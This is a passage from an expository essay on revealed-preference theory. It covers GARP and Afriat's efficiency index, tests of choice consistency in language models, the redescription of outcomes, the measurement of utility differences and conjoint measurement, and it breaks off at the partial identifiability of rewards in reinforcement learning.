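GARP either holds or fails, so a consumer who makes one small mistake fails it just as a random chooser does. Afriat therefore proposed a way to discount small violations. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count xₜ as revealed at least as good as xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than e times what the consumer spent on xₜ. Lowering e removes comparisons and so can remove violations. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also called Afriat's efficiency index, is the highest value that e can approach or reach without a violation. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes it as the most common measure of how close choices come to full consistency, and likens an index of 0.95 to throwing away 5% of the budget.

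In the example, each rejected bundle cost 4/5 as much as the one the consumer bought. If e is above 0.8, both strict preferences remain, and so does the cycle. At 0.8, both comparisons hold with equality, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.8. The consumer spent 10 on two bundles that would have cost 8 if bought in the opposite order. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle when it cost 4 and sell it to the consumer when it cost 5, for a profit of 2 per pair.

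The index can also fail to reflect large losses, because removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle. Suppose the consumer buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) as before, but buys (3, 1) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices, (3, 1) also costs 5, so the first purchase reveals that (1, 2) is at least as good. At the second prices, (3, 1) costs 7 and (1, 2) only 4, so the second purchase reveals a strict preference for (3, 1). This violates GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous distribution, the consumer spends the whole budget each time, and each choice depends only on the current prices and income.

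### Tests on language models

Andrews argues that these tests suit AI systems because an evaluator can generate any number of budgets and needs no list of correct answers. He also proposes training models with a penalty equal to one minus the CCEI. He stresses that a model with no violations could still have a terrible utility function.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test, on GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. In each of 25 tasks the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were payments from two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to the model and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues repeated each set of tasks 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States. They then restated the prices, replacing "1 point = X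 units" with "Y points = 1 unit", and in a separate variation listed 11 options instead of allowing any division. The average indices were:

| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices restated | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

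The standard tasks were hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But GPT-3.5's scores fell when the prices were restated, even though the affordable bundles stayed the same, so its consistency depended on wording that should not matter. Human subjects' scores also fell in these variations, but by less.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave the risk and social tasks to four later models. Average indices were between 0.994 and 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and between 0.953 and 0.994 for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Offering a list of options lowered only the small models' scores. Assigning a persona, such as an occupation, made no significant difference for any model. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance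 with GARP, so the effect of personas is unsettled.

High scores on these tasks are weaker evidence than they look. Chen and colleagues note that, with only two goods, checking pairs of purchases detects every inconsistency that checking longer chains would. The tasks therefore never test whether a model can keep a long chain consistent. Andrews expects GARP to be harder to satisfy with more goods. A model passes the risk tasks if it ranks the gambles consistently, whether or not it ranks them by expected utility. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's stronger condition does test for expected utility, but *Revealed Rationality* reports that nobody appears to have applied it to language models.

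Moral questions have produced more violations. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) put five ethical questions to 39 models in 161 rounds, asking for example whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each round the model chose one of 100 sets of answers, drawn so that changing one answer forced changes in the others, much as a budget does. A model could pass despite some violations, as long as its consistency index was higher than those of 95% of simulated random choosers facing the same options. Seven models passed at this 5% level, when about two would pass by luck. The other 32 could not be distinguished from random choosers by this standard, although Seror notes that the restricted lists might force even a consistent model into some violations.

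Several studies from 2026 use choices from short lists instead of budgets. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third option that was plainly worse could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed a model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

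Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less order in moral judgements. They gave five models twelve sets of seven wrongs, such as betraying a group or hurting someone physically, and asked which wrong was worse in every pair within a set. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. This is far more often than chance, since coin tosses would produce a ranking in about one set in 416. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 sets out of 12. But reversing the order of the two wrongs in the question changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers over all twelve sets gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but for at least three of them it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

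The models in that study answered without reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models followed the VNM axioms much more closely when they used additional reasoning.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so their most frequent answers can form a cycle even when each answer follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a model follows the ranking A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A a third of the time and C > A > B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think something similar happens in practice. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four subjects, including jokes and whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B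 would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. One ranking with random noise could not account for the models' inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better. On the car dilemmas, the best-fitting number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

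Choices do not always fit even a mixture of rankings. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose among 18 Apple Watches. Each model answered 2,000 queries for each of 8,807 menus, with the items in random order. For both models, the results rejected the hypothesis that some mixture of rankings of the watches produced the answers. With more than 17 million answers from each model, the test could detect small departures from that hypothesis, so the rejection alone does not imply that either model would be a poor shopping assistant.

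*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. They also depend on what the tester counts as the same option. Andrews would count it as a violation if a model chose differently after a mere rewording of the problem, but he would not require consistency between different roles, such as a shopper and a pension adviser. Wasson and colleagues think a change of ranking may be reasonable when the wrongs become more severe, but not when the same two wrongs appear in reverse order.

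### Describing outcomes until the cycle disappears

An apparent cycle may not be a cycle if the tester has wrongly treated different options as the same. The philosopher John Broome gives an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

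These choices form a cycle among three holidays, but Maurice could reply that there are four. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful, whereas staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. His ranking would then be:

1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains

This ranking is transitive and explains all three choices.

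The same method works for any choices. We label each option with the menu that contained it, so that "tea, when coffee was the alternative" and "tea, when milk was the alternative" become different outcomes. No outcome then appears in more than one menu, so we can give utility 1 to whatever the agent chose from each menu and 0 to everything else, and every choice maximises utility. The consumer who bought more of whichever drink was more expensive also becomes consistent if we include the price in the description of each bundle. Some people enjoy buying expensive things, so this description isn't always far-fetched.

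A complete ranking of these finer outcomes must include comparisons that no choice could reveal. Maurice can never choose between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains, because what he turns down depends on what was available. Broome calls such preferences nonpractical. Maurice can claim whichever nonpractical preferences he needs, because nobody can check them against his choices.

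### Momentary states and whole histories

Richard Ngo raises the same problem for agents that act over time in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), an essay on whether advanced AI systems must appear coherent. He considers two definitions of coherent behaviour that differ in what counts as an outcome.

Under the first definition, an outcome is a world state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. An agent is coherent under this definition if we can assign each state a fixed value such that the agent always acts to maximize the expected total of these values from then on. Under the second definition, an outcome is a trajectory, the entire course of the universe from beginning to end. An agent is coherent under this definition if its choices fit some utility function over trajectories.

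Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the current city and the money matter, and the traveller could have stayed put, this is incoherent under the first definition. Moving to the best of the three cities and staying there would be at least as good at every later moment, and it would save the remaining fares. Under the second definition, the traveller may prefer a life that includes a round trip enough to pay $150 for it.

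The second definition excludes no observed behaviour. Let h be the history that actually occurs, and define

u(h) = 1, and u(h′) = 0 for every other history h′.

Every action the agent took led to h, and any other action would have led to a history with utility 0, so each action was strictly the best available. Ngo credits this observation to Rohin Shah. Complete indifference also fits every choice, but under this function the agent strictly prefers what it did. The function is also the VNM utility of an agent that satisfies all four axioms and ranks gambles by their probability of producing h.

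The function fits everything because we write it down only after seeing what happened. If the traveller can be in any of the three cities on each of ten days, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible itineraries, and for each one there is a utility function of this kind that ranks it highest. Knowing that the traveller maximises one of these functions doesn't help us predict the next day's city.

The first definition is more restrictive, but Ngo thinks it excludes some reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read a certain book in each of the next thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether this happened. He also thinks the definition rules out no behaviour if states are described completely. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so the final state differs from the first and the trip is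 not a cycle. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's overall argument.

### Restoring the test

One response is to limit which differences count. Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Maurice's cowardice might qualify, since it may be rational to care about being a coward. The presence of milk on the menu would not justify a preference between two otherwise identical cups of tea. We apply such limits all the time. In another of Ngo's examples, someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. We would normally call this inconsistent, although by the second offer the person also remembers refusing the first.

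Broome's rule makes transitivity testable again, but it relies on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which the axioms don't provide. This is especially difficult for followers of David Hume, who hold that reason doesn't assess what people ultimately want. James Dreier, who defends decision theory as an account of practical rationality in *Rational Preference* (1996), is sympathetic to Hume's view. On that view, consistency among preferences is a large part of what rationality can demand, so it can demand much less if redescribing the outcomes can make any preferences consistent.

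A Humean can instead ask which outcomes the agent distinguishes. We have some reason to accept Maurice's four outcomes if he says, before he faces any of the choices, that staying at home would be worse after turning down the mountains, but less reason if he thinks of the distinction only when someone points out the cycle. The method depends on honest and accurate answers, which are hard to verify for nonpractical preferences. It is weaker still for language models, given the evidence Wasson and colleagues cite that models' stated values do not predict their later judgements.

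Ngo points out that the VNM axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences between all pairs of lotteries, not just the few choices it actually makes. For example, an agent might prefer a round trip to a one-way trip, a one-way trip to staying put, and staying put to a round trip. These preferences violate transitivity even though each option is a whole trajectory.

However, knowing an agent's policy in one predictable environment is not enough to rule out utility maximisation. The policy specifies what the agent would do at every point it might reach. We can define a history's utility as the number of steps at which the agent's action follows the policy. From any point, continuing to follow the policy then gives the highest utility still available, and any departure gives less. Every such policy therefore maximises some utility function. This works because two histories in the same environment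 diverge at only one point, so the agent never chooses between them twice.

We can create that second opportunity only by changing which trips are available. We could close some roads so that the traveller can take only two of the three trips, then repeat the experiment with a different pair. People would remember earlier rounds, which would make each round different, but a language model can start every round with no record of the others. Ngo allows that memory loss might be a counterexample to his claim that states never recur, but he thinks it would not change his overall point. A closed road is also part of the world's history, so someone defending the traveller could say that a round trip with the coast road open is a different outcome from the same trip with it closed. The experiment can reveal a cycle only if we first assume that the traveller does not care about roads it never takes.

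## Can choices among sure options show how much more one thing is preferred?

Suppose an agent prefers drink A to B, B to C and C to D. For any utility function u that represents this ranking,

u(A) − u(D) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(D)].

All three terms on the right are positive, so the gap between A and D is always larger than the gap between B and C. But the first table of utility functions showed that the ranking does not determine whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

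### Gaps that the ranking settles

*Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that a ranking can settle some comparisons of utility differences, though economists often state that these differences have no meaning when utility is ordinal. A ranking settles which of two gaps is larger whenever every utility function for that ranking gives the same answer. This happens when one gap lies inside the other, or when we compare an improvement with a change for the worse. If A, B, C and D are ranked in that order, the ranking does not settle the comparison when one gap lies wholly above the other, like A to B and C to D, or when the two overlap, like A to C and B to D.

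The four drinks form six gaps, which makes 15 pairs of gaps to compare. The ranking settles nine of these comparisons and leaves six open. Baccelli instead fixes two pairs of drinks and goes through all 24 strict rankings of the four, a third of which leave the comparison between the two pairs open.

The settled comparisons also fit together. Write (a, b) ≥ (c, d) when a is better than b by at least as much as c is better than d, with a change for the worse counting as negative. Theories that measure differences usually impose conditions like these:

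- Completeness: for any two gaps, one is at least as large as the other.
- Transitivity: if (a, b) ≥ (c, d) and (c, d) ≥ (e, f), then (a, b) ≥ (e, f).
- Reversal: turning both gaps round reverses the comparison. If (a, b) ≥ (c, d), then (d, c) ≥ (b, a).
- Concatenation: larger parts make a larger whole. If (a, b) ≥ (c, d) and (b, e) ≥ (d, f), then (a, e) ≥ (c, f).
- Separability: if a makes a larger gap than c when we measure both from b, it also does so when we measure both from d.
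- The Archimedean condition: no endless series of equal upward steps fits between two outcomes.

Baccelli proves that the comparisons settled by a ranking satisfy all of these except completeness. For concatenation, suppose every utility function for the ranking makes both parts of one gap at least as large as the corresponding parts of another. Adding the two inequalities shows that the whole of the first gap is at least as large as the whole of the second. The Archimedean condition holds trivially, because a ranking alone never makes two successive upward steps equal.

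In 1938 Paul Samuelson saw "absolutely no a priori reason" why a person's preferences should obey concatenation. Baccelli's result partly answers this objection, because any ranking that a utility function can represent already obeys concatenation wherever the ranking alone determines how gaps in preference compare. The proof that a family of utility functions can represent these partial comparisons uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato, whose *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (2012) covers agents who can compare only some gaps.

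None of this produces a scale. We could settle the six open comparisons by picking one utility function for the ranking and comparing the differences between its values, but another function for the same ranking would settle them differently, so the answers have to come from the agent.

### Comparing gaps directly

In his *Manual* of 1909, Pareto remarked that a consumer might know whether moving from one basket of goods to a second was more satisfying than moving from a third to a fourth. He set the idea aside because he thought such judgements too imprecise for science. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange returned to the passage and argued that a consumer who could compare these transitions would have a cardinal utility function. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, Lange's proof was unsound. The mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one in 1936, with axioms for a relation between pairs of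 options. Moscati concludes in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* that cardinal utility grew out of this discussion and was introduced by the same economists who were replacing measurable utility with rankings.

Such answers yield a scale. Suppose someone choosing the length of a holiday judges that going from no days to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 10, or from 10 to 19. If we set the utility of no holiday at 0 and of 4 days at 1, then 10 days must have utility 2 and 19 days utility 3. A series of equal steps like this is called a standard sequence. To find the utility of lengths in between, we use smaller steps, for example by finding the number of days that divides the first improvement in half.

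This method needs outcomes that fall in the right places. The usual assumption is solvability: if a gap is smaller than (c, e) and larger than (d, e), then some outcome f makes (f, e) exactly equal to it. The Archimedean condition ensures that counting steps eventually reaches every outcome. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, gives a general theorem of this kind. Given solvability, a utility function u exists such that

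(a, b) ≥ (c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

if and only if the comparison of gaps is a weak order and satisfies concatenation, separability, the Archimedean condition and neutrality, which makes the gap between any outcome and itself the same size. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a version for a continuous range of outcomes, where a continuous weak order needs only reversal and concatenation. In that setting, the holidaymaker's utility is unique up to unit and zero point, provided that we represent gaps by differences.

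With only a few outcomes, even complete answers about which differences in preference are larger can leave the utility scale partly undetermined. Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, gives three outcomes the utilities 10, 6 and 0, and then 10, 7 and 0. Both functions put every gap in the same order, but the middle outcome is six tenths of the way up in the first and seven tenths in the second. The agent's answers show only that it lies above the halfway point. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs called this an ordered metric scale, which carries more information than an ordinal scale but less than an interval scale. Solvability would determine the scale, but Gerasimou points out in his earlier *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (2019) that a finite set of outcomes can satisfy it only if neighbouring outcomes are equally far apart. An agent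 who ranks tea, then coffee, then milk would have to place coffee exactly halfway between the other two.

Gerasimou also objects to the precision the theory attributes to people. If utility is cardinal, the ratio between any two unequal gaps in utility is a definite number, so someone might prefer school A to school B exactly 2.37 times as much as they prefer school C to school D. They don't have to report that number, since it follows from a very large set of judgements of "more", "less" or "the same". But the theory assumes that they could make all those judgements consistently.

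His alternative is to keep the order of the gaps and stop adding them up. Suppose an agent with the ranking A, B, C, D orders the gaps, from largest to smallest, as

A–D, B–D, A–C, B–C, A–B, C–D.

No utility function reproduces this order, although it looks coherent because every gap is larger than the gaps inside it. The agent ranks B–D above A–C. Both gaps include the stretch from B to C, and removing it leaves C–D and A–B, so C–D would have to be larger than A–B. But the agent ranks C–D last. Judgements about gaps can therefore be orderly without behaving like distances along a line, and whether a particular agent's judgements behave that way is a question of fact.

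### Turning gaps into choices

Lange's critics doubted that behaviour could show how much more a person prefers one thing to another. R. G. D. Allen, who with Hicks had rebuilt consumer theory on preference rankings, objected in 1935 that comparisons of such differences rest on introspection or questioning and cannot be expressed in acts of choice. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955), the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed three procedures that might reveal these differences through choices that involve no risk.

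One method uses money to compare differences in preference. Suppose Jones owns a radio and a bicycle and would like to upgrade both. If he would pay up to $30 to replace the radio and up to $20 to replace the bicycle, the difference in preference between the old and new radio is larger than that between the old and new bicycle. Suppes and Winet reply to the complaint that this merely measures utility in money. They assume only that a person would pay more for a larger difference, so we can infer from the payments which difference is larger, but not that it is one and a half times as large.

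We can see what this requires by writing Jones's utility as a sum, with u(x) for each item he owns and g(m) for his money. If he starts with m dollars, the most he will pay to replace y with x is the amount p for which

g(m) − g(m − p) = u(x) − u(y).

Since g increases with money, a larger gap on the right means a larger p, however curved g is. Baccelli and Mongin identify two assumptions behind the procedure. Money must be separable from the goods, meaning that Jones ranks amounts of money the same way whatever goods he owns. His preferences must also be continuous, or there may be no sum that exactly offsets an improvement. If Jones cared about goods first and about money only to break ties, he would give up all his money for either replacement, and we could not use his payments to compare the gaps.

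The sum in the formula requires more than separability in that sense. It also requires an extra dollar to be worth the same to Jones whichever goods he has. If one of the improvements were a holiday, he might offer little for it so that he had money to spend while he was away, and his low offer would not mean that he hardly wanted to go.

The second procedure asks how long Jones would work to exchange one option for another he prefers. The longer he would work, the larger the difference in preference between the two. This procedure relies on the same assumptions as the first. Suppes and Winet need a commodity whose marginal utility is always positive or always negative, and labour qualifies if Jones always prefers less of it. Labour must also be separable from the goods, which fails if the prize is a long novel and the work takes up the free evenings he would spend reading it.

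The third procedure uses no currency. A housewife who owns none of six household appliances receives two of them at random, say a toaster and a floor waxer. She must then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, Suppes and Winet infer that the waffle iron improves on the toaster by at least as much as the blender improves on the waxer. By repeating this with other appliances, an experimenter could compare the differences in preference between all pairs of appliances.

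Donald Davidson, then their colleague at Stanford, suggested a simpler description of her decision. She is choosing between two pairs of appliances, the waffle iron with the waxer and the toaster with the blender. If the utility of a pair is the sum of the utilities of its members, she prefers the first pair exactly when

u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) > u(toaster) + u(blender),

and moving two terms across gives

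u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) > u(blender) − u(waxer).

Comparing the gaps therefore amounts to stating an ordinary preference between sure options, on the assumption that the appliances' utilities add. Suppes and Winet say that the appliances must be independent, meaning that having one doesn't make another more or less useful. A mixer and a blender do some of the same jobs, so a woman who has a toaster and a blender might refuse to swap the toaster for a mixer, even though she would much prefer the mixer to the toaster if she had no other appliances.

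Another difficulty is that when both trades are for the worse, she would keep what she has unless the experimenter forced her to give something up. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this stops the result from counting as a choice, since experiments on decisions always put people in situations they did not seek. They add that if reversal holds, we can avoid forcing her by observing which of two improvements she prefers and inferring which of the two opposite losses she would find worse.

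The axioms in the 1955 paper do not quite match these procedures. One of them makes the gap from x to y equal to the gap from y to x, so the direction of a difference doesn't count, only its size. Baccelli and Mongin find this absurd as a claim about preference, because it would leave a person indifferent between moving up and moving down. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) uses undirected differences to represent how easy two options are to compare, and keeps directed differences for intensity of preference. Suppes and his collaborators published axioms for directed differences in 1971. On the experimental side, Suppes and Duncan Luce wrote in 1965 that they knew of no attempt to measure utility differences by having people pay or work.

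### Trade-offs between features

Davidson's redescription suggests a more general method. If outcomes have several features, we can ask how much of one feature compensates for a change in another. The measurement of several features together, from a ranking of their combinations, is called conjoint measurement. Its aim is an additive representation,

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ),

where each feature has its own function and the ranking follows the total.

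Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem in 1960. Wakker's version applies when at least three features matter to the agent and each feature ranges over a connected set, such as an interval of numbers. A continuous additive representation then exists if and only if the ranking is a continuous weak order that satisfies independence. Independence means that if two outcomes share a level of some feature, changing that level for both does not change which outcome the agent prefers.

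Suppose someone choosing among bundles of tea, coffee and milk prefers two packets of tea and one of coffee to one of tea and two of coffee when there is no milk. Under independence, she must have the same preference when both bundles also contain five bottles of milk. But if she takes milk in coffee and never in tea, she might well change her mind, and then no additive function could represent her ranking.

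With only two features, independence is too weak. It requires that more tea is better at every level of coffee if it is better at one, and conversely, which many non-additive rankings also satisfy. Wakker adds the Thomsen condition:

if (a, t) ~ (b, s) and (b, u) ~ (c, t), then (a, u) ~ (c, s).

Additive utilities guarantee this, because adding the two equations and cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves the third. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013), a reprint of the 1960 paper, Debreu bases his proofs on Thomsen's result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. With two features, these families correspond to the lines of constant tea, the lines of constant coffee and the indifference curves.

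Suppose someone scores a bundle by giving one point for every packet and an extra point for every matched pair of tea and coffee. Writing tea first, the scores include:

| Bundle | Packets | Matched pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| (6, 1) | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| (6, 2) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The first two bundles tie, and so do the next two. The Thomsen condition then requires the last two to tie, but this person prefers (4, 4). No additive function can therefore represent the ranking, even though more of either drink is always better. Six sure bundles are enough to show this, so choices without risk can refute the hypothesis that an agent's utilities add.

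Confirming the hypothesis is harder. Wakker notes that for finite sets of outcomes, the necessary and sufficient conditions form an infinite list, with no straightforward way to test them all. Theorists therefore assume a richer set of outcomes. Debreu assumes continuity. In 1971, Suppes and three colleagues developed an alternative that uses an Archimedean condition and restricted solvability. Restricted solvability requires that if one amount of tea makes a bundle at least as good as some target, and another amount makes it no better than the target, then some amount makes it exactly as good. Wakker prefers this approach because it covers more cases. He also warns that although no observation can refute continuity alone, continuity combined with the other conditions can rule out observable choices.

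### Equal steps for a product

An agent might rank bundles of tea and coffee by the product x × y, where x is the amount of tea and y the amount of coffee, both positive. This agent prefers (3, 3) to (8, 1) because 9 is more than 8. To measure tea, we use a fixed change in coffee as a yardstick, say from one packet to two. We first find how much tea, with one packet of coffee, is exactly as good as one packet of tea with two of coffee. The answer is two packets. We then repeat the question starting from two packets of tea, and so on.

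| Tea | The indifference that finds it | Steps above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting point | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) ~ (1, 2) | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 1) ~ (2, 2) | 2 |
| 8 | (8, 1) ~ (4, 2) | 3 |

Each increase in tea compensates for the same change in coffee, so if the utilities of tea and coffee add, the increases are equal in utility. The tea amounts 1, 2, 4 and 8 form a standard sequence, and the number of steps from 1 to x is the logarithm of x to base 2. If we instead use the change from three packets of coffee to six as the yardstick, then (2, 3) ~ (1, 6) and (4, 3) ~ (2, 6), so the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 are again equal. A smaller yardstick lets us measure the amounts in between. For instance, the change from 1 to about 1.41 packets of coffee divides each step in half.

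Solvability matters here because each question must have an exact answer. If tea came only in whole packets, no amount would lie half a step above 2, since that would be about 2.83 packets. The Archimedean condition ensures that repeated doubling eventually passes any amount of tea.

An agent who ranks bundles by x + y instead has the evenly spaced sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. An agent with utility x² + y², who dislikes mixtures, has the sequence 1, 2, √7, √10, where the last two terms are about 2.65 and 3.16. Exact indifferences between bundles can distinguish these two agents, although purchases at market prices could not in the previous section, because indifferences reveal trade-offs at bundles that neither agent would buy.

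So the ranking does contain information about trade-offs, and it is tempting to conclude that the first agent gains as much from going from 4 packets of tea to 8 as from going from 1 to 2. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(x × y) = log x + log y.

The logarithm is strictly increasing, so x × y and log x + log y give the same ranking of bundles and therefore the same choices. With base-2 logarithms, the sum gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 packets of tea the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, which rise in equal steps. The product gives them the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the last increase is four times the first.

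On the sum scale, going from one packet of tea to two always adds one step to utility, however much coffee there is. On the product scale, it adds 1 when there is one packet of coffee and 5 when there are five, but it always doubles utility. The sum's fixed difference is convenient, and the product's fixed ratio is a matching convenience. The ranking guarantees that some such constant exists, and our choice of format determines whether it appears as a difference or a ratio.

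Direct comparisons of gaps have the same limitation. Baccelli and Mongin take a utility function u whose differences represent an agent's comparisons and replace it with w = eᵘ. Then u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d) exactly when w(a)/w(b) is at least as large as w(c)/w(d). The holidaymaker who judged the steps from 0 to 4, 4 to 10 and 10 to 19 days equal could therefore have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8, if we represent the size of an improvement by a ratio instead of a difference. Her scale is only relatively cardinal, even though she compared the gaps directly.

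### What ordinalists deny

Baccelli and Mongin divide ordinalism into three claims. The first is that utility functions only represent preferences, the second is that preferences only put options in order, and the third is that choices provide evidence only about that order. They think textbooks conflate several claims when they argue, as they often do, that utility must be ordinal because it only represents preferences. That conclusion follows only if we also accept the second claim.

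Among the critics of ordinalism, Lange and his followers rejected the second claim because they thought preferences also differ in strength, but they kept the third and relied on introspection. Suppes rejected both claims. He and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed" of introspection in fields such as welfare economics, but Suppes thought that choices gave more secure measurements.

Baccelli and Mongin defend Suppes's approach only for choice under certainty, preferably in the form of swaps, and reject his attempts to read strength of preference from gambles or from the frequency of random choices. They argue that under certainty the axioms are about preference differences from the start, and the housewife's trades are ordinary choices. They concede that the resulting scale depends on its format and is not like a measurement of temperature. They do not think this undermines their defense,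 because a function can represent preference differences even if other kinds of function also do.

An ordinalist can reasonably reply that every trade in the kitchen is a choice between two pairs of appliances, and a ranking of pairs accounts for all of them. We compare the sizes of improvements only when we split the utility of a pair into a part for each appliance. We can split it into parts that add only if the woman's choices satisfy certain conditions, and if they do, we can also split it into factors that multiply. The swaps can therefore show that her preferences have a structure that most rankings lack. To conclude that one improvement matters more to her than another, we must also assume that her willingness to make a swap reflects the size of the improvement. Baccelli and Mongin find that assumption natural, but the choices are only consistent with it and do not establish it.

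A ranking contains some information about the size of the gaps between options, and ordinalists are less convincing when they treat it as containing none. Baccelli credits the economist David Mayston with noticing this in 1974, in a discussion of Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Under that rule, it makes no difference whether a voter puts the two options side by side or at opposite ends of a long list, even though the gap between the ends includes every other gap on the list.

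We can learn less from an agent who chooses only among tea, coffee and milk than from Jones or the housewife. Its ranking shows that the gap between tea and milk is the largest of the three, but not which of the other two gaps is larger. To learn more, we would have to offer drinks together with money, work or other goods. These combinations are new outcomes, but they are still sure options, and the agent's preferences among them are still a ranking. If that ranking satisfies the conditions for a sum, it gives coffee a definite place between tea and milk on the additive scale, which choices among the three drinks alone could not do.

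## Can an agent's rewards be recovered from how it ranks courses of action?

Many decisions come in sequences. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. Its researchers usually give each step a value, called a reward, and assume that the agent ranks courses of action by the sum of their rewards. Like the additive rankings of bundles, such a ranking has more structure than a bare ranking of drinks. But the individual rewards are harder to recover than the sums.

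### Rewards and returns

The standard model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states and a set of actions. If the process is deterministic, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. A reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) to the step in which action a leads from state s to state s′. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is

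G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent at home can walk to a café, which serves tea and milk, or to a kiosk, which serves only coffee. The outing ends with the drink, and all later rewards are 0. The rewards are −1 for either walk, 8 for tea, 6 for coffee and 2 for milk, and γ is 1/2. The tea trajectory has a return of −1 + 8/2 = 3, the coffee trajectory 2 and the milk trajectory 0.

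An observer who sees the agent walk to the café and order tea learns very little about these five rewards. If this is the agent's only best path, tea must have a higher reward than milk, and the tea trajectory must have a higher return than the coffee trajectory. Many other rewards meet both conditions. For example, the rewards could be 12 for the walk to the café, −4 for tea, −5 for milk, −1 for the walk to the kiosk and 20 for coffee. The returns are then 10 for tea, 9.5 for milk and 9 for coffee, so the agent still chooses tea, even though tea's reward is negative and coffee's is the highest of the five.

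*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how far the rewards remain undetermined when an observer has unlimited data of a given kind. It identifies which changes to the rewards would leave the data exactly the same, so that the observer could not detect them.

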